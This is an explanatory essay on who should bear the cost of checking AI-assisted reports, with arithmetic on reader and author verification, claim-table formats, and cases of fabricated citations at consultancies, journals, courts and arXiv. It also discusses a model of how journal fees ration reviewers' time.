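### One author and twenty readers

Suppose 20 cities receive the bus report, and one careful reader in each checks all 200 claims. Each check takes 20 hours, so the readers spend 400 hours in total. At $30 an hour, their time costs $12,000, compared with $600 if the author checks every claim once. Each extra claim adds two hours of checking across the 20 readers, even if the author added it in a second.

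Readers shouldn't simply trust the author's check, so some rechecking is still necessary. If a report has n claims and R readers, and each reader rechecks s claims, having the author check everything first saves time overall when:

n + R × s < R × n

For the bus report, this holds as long as each reader rechecks fewer than 190 claims. If each rechecks ten, the author and readers together spend 40 hours instead of 400. With only one reader, this saves no time unless the author can check faster because the sources are already open.

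Few readers would spend 20 hours checking a report. If 20 readers each spend four hours checking 40 random claims, they spend 80 hours in total and leave only about two of the 200 claims unchecked. But no reader knows what the others found. If they divided the claims and shared the results, they could check the whole report in an hour each.

The repeated checks do have some value. If each reader catches 60% of the wrong claims they check, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 readers will notice a given error, provided they miss errors independently. An author who catches errors at the same rate will find only 60% of them. So readers still need to spot-check, and they need somewhere to report what they find.

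### Report formats that lower the cost

Authors can also make each check quicker. Every format below can be gamed, though.

| Format | How an author can game it | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on claims | Pack several facts into one sentence, or move them to an appendix | Count separate facts, wherever they appear |
| Exact quotations or passage links | Quote out of context | Read the surrounding text for a few of them |
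| A table of key claims with sources | Leave out the weakest claims | List the key claims before looking at the table |
| Sourced facts kept apart from inferences | Call an unsupported fact an inference | Ask which facts each inference rests on |
| A record of what was checked and by whom | Tick claims without opening the source | Recheck a random few |

Only the second format has experimental evidence on checking time. Irons and colleagues found that showing people passages reduced it by 28%. A search program selected those passages, whereas an author may have a reason to leave something out. For example, an author might quote "electric buses cut fuel costs by 40%" from a sentence that continues "on flat routes, but by only 15% on hilly ones". The quotation would be accurate but would mislead readers in a hilly city.

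Limiting the number of claims reduces checking time, since a report with 50 claims takes five hours to check instead of 20. But authors can get round a limit by splitting their work across several publications. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, is receiving more "salami papers", single studies split into several articles.

Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, gives a good example of the last two formats. The paper includes a census of 500 economics journals, for which AI search agents looked up whether each one charges authors to submit. Fourie separates the journals by the evidence behind each answer:

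| Result | Journals |
|---|---|
| Charges a fee | 113 |
| A retrieved statement says there is no fee | 42 |
| The search found no sign of a fee | 337 |
| Admits only members of a society | 1 |
| Unresolved | 7 |

The table shows that 89% of the 379 no-fee entries rest on a search that found nothing, so a reader knows where a missed web page could change the result.

Fourie also describes the checks. A second automated search of 146 of the records contradicted the first on whether there was a fee in five of them. A blind check by hand of nine disputed records and 20 others then led to corrections of two fee classifications and three amounts. Because Fourie chose some of these records for being disputed, the corrections don't give an error rate for the whole census. The two automated searches could also have missed the same page. Still, this account is much more useful than the paper's general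 statement that its author reviewed every claim, because a careless author could write that too.

For the bus report, a combined table might look like this:

| Key claim | Kind | Basis | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs €0.20 per kilometre | Sourced fact | Quoted passage, operator's accounts, page 14 | Author, who corrected it from €0.02 |
| Each bus saves €12,000 a year | Calculation | €0.44 for diesel minus €0.20, times 50,000 km | A colleague |
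| Savings will be similar on hilly routes | Inference | Two trials on flat routes | Nobody |

The last row may be the most useful to a reader with little time. The rest of the record is worth testing by rechecking a random sample of claims. If an author ticked all 200 claims without opening the sources, and 40 were wrong, a sample of ten would have a 90% chance of including at least one wrong claim.

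### What happened when authors did not check

In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports that the consulting firm PwC Middle East had published between 2024 and 2026. One of them, *Transforming Governance*, promotes a framework called Citizen Pulse for collecting citizens' views. PwC wrote that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it, but none of the cited sources mentioned the framework. GPTZero found that PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name from 2018 to 2023, but these seemed unrelated to the framework.

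The citations were also hard to use. Seven of the 17 references in *Transforming Governance* had no footnote linking them to a claim, and six led to the home pages of companies or governments. A reader who wanted to check a claim about Denmark would have had to search the country's whole public-service portal.

Another of the reports put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, but the source it cited, from the International Energy Agency, gave 3.58 million. GPTZero traced the larger number to the agency's figure for electric cars sold in China since 2010. An author with the page open could have caught the error in a minute or two. Instead, every careful reader had to find it. GPTZero also shows three chatbots repeating false claims from one of the PwC reports to people who may never have seen the report.

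GPTZero chose the examples, so readers can't tell from them what share of PwC's claims were wrong. The Financial Times verified the findings before publishing them, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). PwC replied that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". That would be enough where the claim was sound and only the citation was bad, but PwC would need to remove any false claims.

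Governments have paid for reports with similar faults. Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department in October 2025 for a report with invented citations, writes Ghani, an accounting manager, in an accountancy magazine. Deloitte Canada had a similar case a month later. EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after one investigation found that up to 60% of its references were invented. The EY report also contradicted itself, which its author could have found without opening any source. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30% to 50% were unused, but later pages put the unused points alone above $200 billion.

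#### The Lancet audit

The largest count of invented references comes from medicine. In a research letter in The Lancet in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported on 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in an open-access archive. The papers contained 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers kept the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main database of medical articles, and used software to look them up. An AI system helped separate invented references from real ones with formatting differences, such as shortened titles.

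They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The researchers found that only about one in 24,000 references was fabricated, but the true rate is probably higher. Their audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. As Practical Neurology points out, they estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones the software missed. They also could not tell how many came from AI tools, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake studies.

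At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had had only weeks to deal with the newest papers, but some were three years old. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

Two news reports about the audit contained mistakes. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, with two digits swapped. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* calls the letter a systematic review. An author who cited either article without opening the original letter would repeat its mistake.

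Topaz began the audit after nearly publishing an invented reference himself, which an AI tool had inserted while polishing his paper (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*). He studies AI in healthcare and knew that models invent references, but he learned of this one only when the journal asked about it. Even an author who has checked every reference in a draft therefore needs to check the list again after the last AI edit.

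### What institutions now require

#### Courts

Courts can punish authors directly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A few weeks earlier, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had begun requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or traditional legal databases.

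The threat of sanctions hasn't ended the problem. By May 2026 the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content, according to Bove. New cases had risen from two or three a month to about five a day. The increase doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, because more lawyers now use AI and more people look for its mistakes.

#### Journals and conferences

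Publishers have started to screen references, but their rules differ. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles back to their authors if some references look suspicious, and usually rejects articles if more than a small proportion do. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen all its journals. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automatic checks before peer review begins, when authors can still fix references easily.

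Peer review is a poor substitute for checking by authors. Fortune reported that GPTZero had found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each had passed three or more reviewers. Submissions to the conference's main track grew from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, which left reviewers less time for each reference list.

References are a good place to start automating checks because whether a cited work exists is a fairly clear question. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference in a conference paper as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. But Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real works are a bigger problem. A journal that checks only whether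 references exist won't catch those.

#### Firms

EY, like KPMG, withdrew its report. PwC told reporters that it has quality-control processes which it expects all staff to follow, but it didn't explain how the errors got past them. Ghani proposes a minimum review for reports written with AI:

- a standard library of prompts
- approved AI tools
- labels that separate AI-written from human-written material
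- performance measures and confidence levels for the output
- a manual check of inputs and sources
- a check that the figures make sense together

Only the last two items on the list test whether the report is right. Checking the sources by hand would have exposed the invented citations, and comparing the figures would have exposed EY's $200 billion error.

#### arXiv

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to obtain an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, they must get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors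 submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Authors can avoid leaving such evidence by running a reference checker and deleting the notes, without checking anything else.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month and three awaiting a decision at once. It had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, so a careless submission uses up one of the author's two for that month.

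The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so large collaborations can get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted. Five co-authors could together submit ten papers a month.

### Fees, triage and more reviewing

Fourie's paper also contains a model of how journals ration reviewers' time. Authors submit a manuscript to one journal at a time, and after a rejection they can try the next one down the ranking. Trying a journal is worth the following amount to the author, before any fee:

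value of trying = D × [N + p × (V − N)] − N − W

V is the value of publishing in this journal, N is the value of going straight to the next one, and p is the chance of acceptance. D is a number below 1 that reduces the value of anything the author has to wait for, and W is the direct cost of waiting. The author submits if the result is at least the fee.

Suppose V is 100, N is 60 and p is 25%. With an instant decision, trying the journal is worth 25% of the 40-point difference between V and N, or 10. If a long wait makes D 0.95 and W 1, the value falls to 5.5. Because the wait alone reduces the value to the author by 4.5, a slow journal can charge a smaller fee than a fast one and still discourage as many submissions.

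Journals run short of completed referee reports. The number they need is the number of submissions, times the share that editors send to referees, times the reports per paper. This invented example assumes two reports per paper:

| Measure | Submissions | Sent to referees | Reports needed | Reports available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 600 |
| A fee that deters 400 submissions | 600 | 50% | 600 | 600 |
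| Stricter triage by editors | 1,000 | 30% | 600 | 600 |
| More reviewing capacity | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three measures balance submissions against refereeing capacity, but each has a different weakness. A fee keeps the authors who most value submitting, and they don't necessarily have the best papers. Stricter triage helps only if editors can recognise weak papers quickly. Fourie cites two studies in which language models separated stronger from weaker papers in economics and finance, but in one of them, showing the models the authors' names and affiliations changed their scores. Paying referees adds capacity only if they write more reports.

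Authors may also respond to a fee at one journal by submitting to another. If rejected authors always try again, up to a limit of five journals, each paper generates up to five submissions. If only half try again after each rejection, the average is 1.94. Reviewers as a group save time only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reviewer reports. Fourie has no data on how authors respond to fees, so the model can't predict how much time a particular fee would save.

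An editor or manager who receives AI-written reports can also require authors to submit a completed table of key claims with every draft. This discourages authors who won't do the work, as a fee would, and saves the reviewer time. An agent could fill in the table with almost no effort, though, so the editor has to recheck a few rows and return the draft if they are wrong. As in Fourie's model, a rejected report can turn up elsewhere, and if the author publishes it on a website, the checking falls to readers again.

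### Objections

#### Honest authors pay for careless ones

Careful authors have to fill out the same forms and wait in the same queue as everyone else. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets moderators' time determine how much science it posts, even though researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can produce sound results much faster than before.

However, careful authors were already facing delays. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. This addresses the complaint about the burden better than it addresses Avasthi's objection. A monthly limit restricts careful and careless authors of three papers equally, while a checking requirement lets careful authors submit as many papers as they can check.

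#### False accusations

An automatic reference checker will sometimes flag a real source. If it wrongly flags 1% of real references, a paper with 50 real references has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. According to Times Higher Education's advice on broken citations, a reference may also fail a search because it leads to an early version of an article or to a copied journal website. A flag or a failed search therefore doesn't prove that the author invented the source.

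A journal can protect innocent authors by questioning them before imposing a penalty, as Topaz's journal did. arXiv's demand for incontrovertible evidence also protects innocent authors, but it lets more of the careless ones avoid a penalty.

Even when a reference is certainly invented, editors disagree about the penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in The Lancet for retracting the paper, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz and David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist, would base the decision on whether the paper's findings depend on the reference. In the audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one had 18 out of 30. Retraction may make authors more careful, but judging each reference's role separates minor lapses from papers whose evidence doesn't exist.

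#### Small institutions

Fees and checking rules are a greater burden for a charity or a small university than for a global consultancy. Fourie found 88 journals that offer waivers to authors in low-income countries, so reduced fees are at least practical. But waivers increase submissions and reduce revenue, so a journal has to allow for both when it sets its fee. Waivers don't help with arXiv's endorsement rule, which is harder for researchers to meet if they know no established author in the field.

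Checking rules can take less work to follow if they depend on what is at stake. Free software can test links, and an author who checks only the 20 key claims in the bus report needs two hours instead of 20 hours. A small organisation could do both and mark everything else as unchecked.
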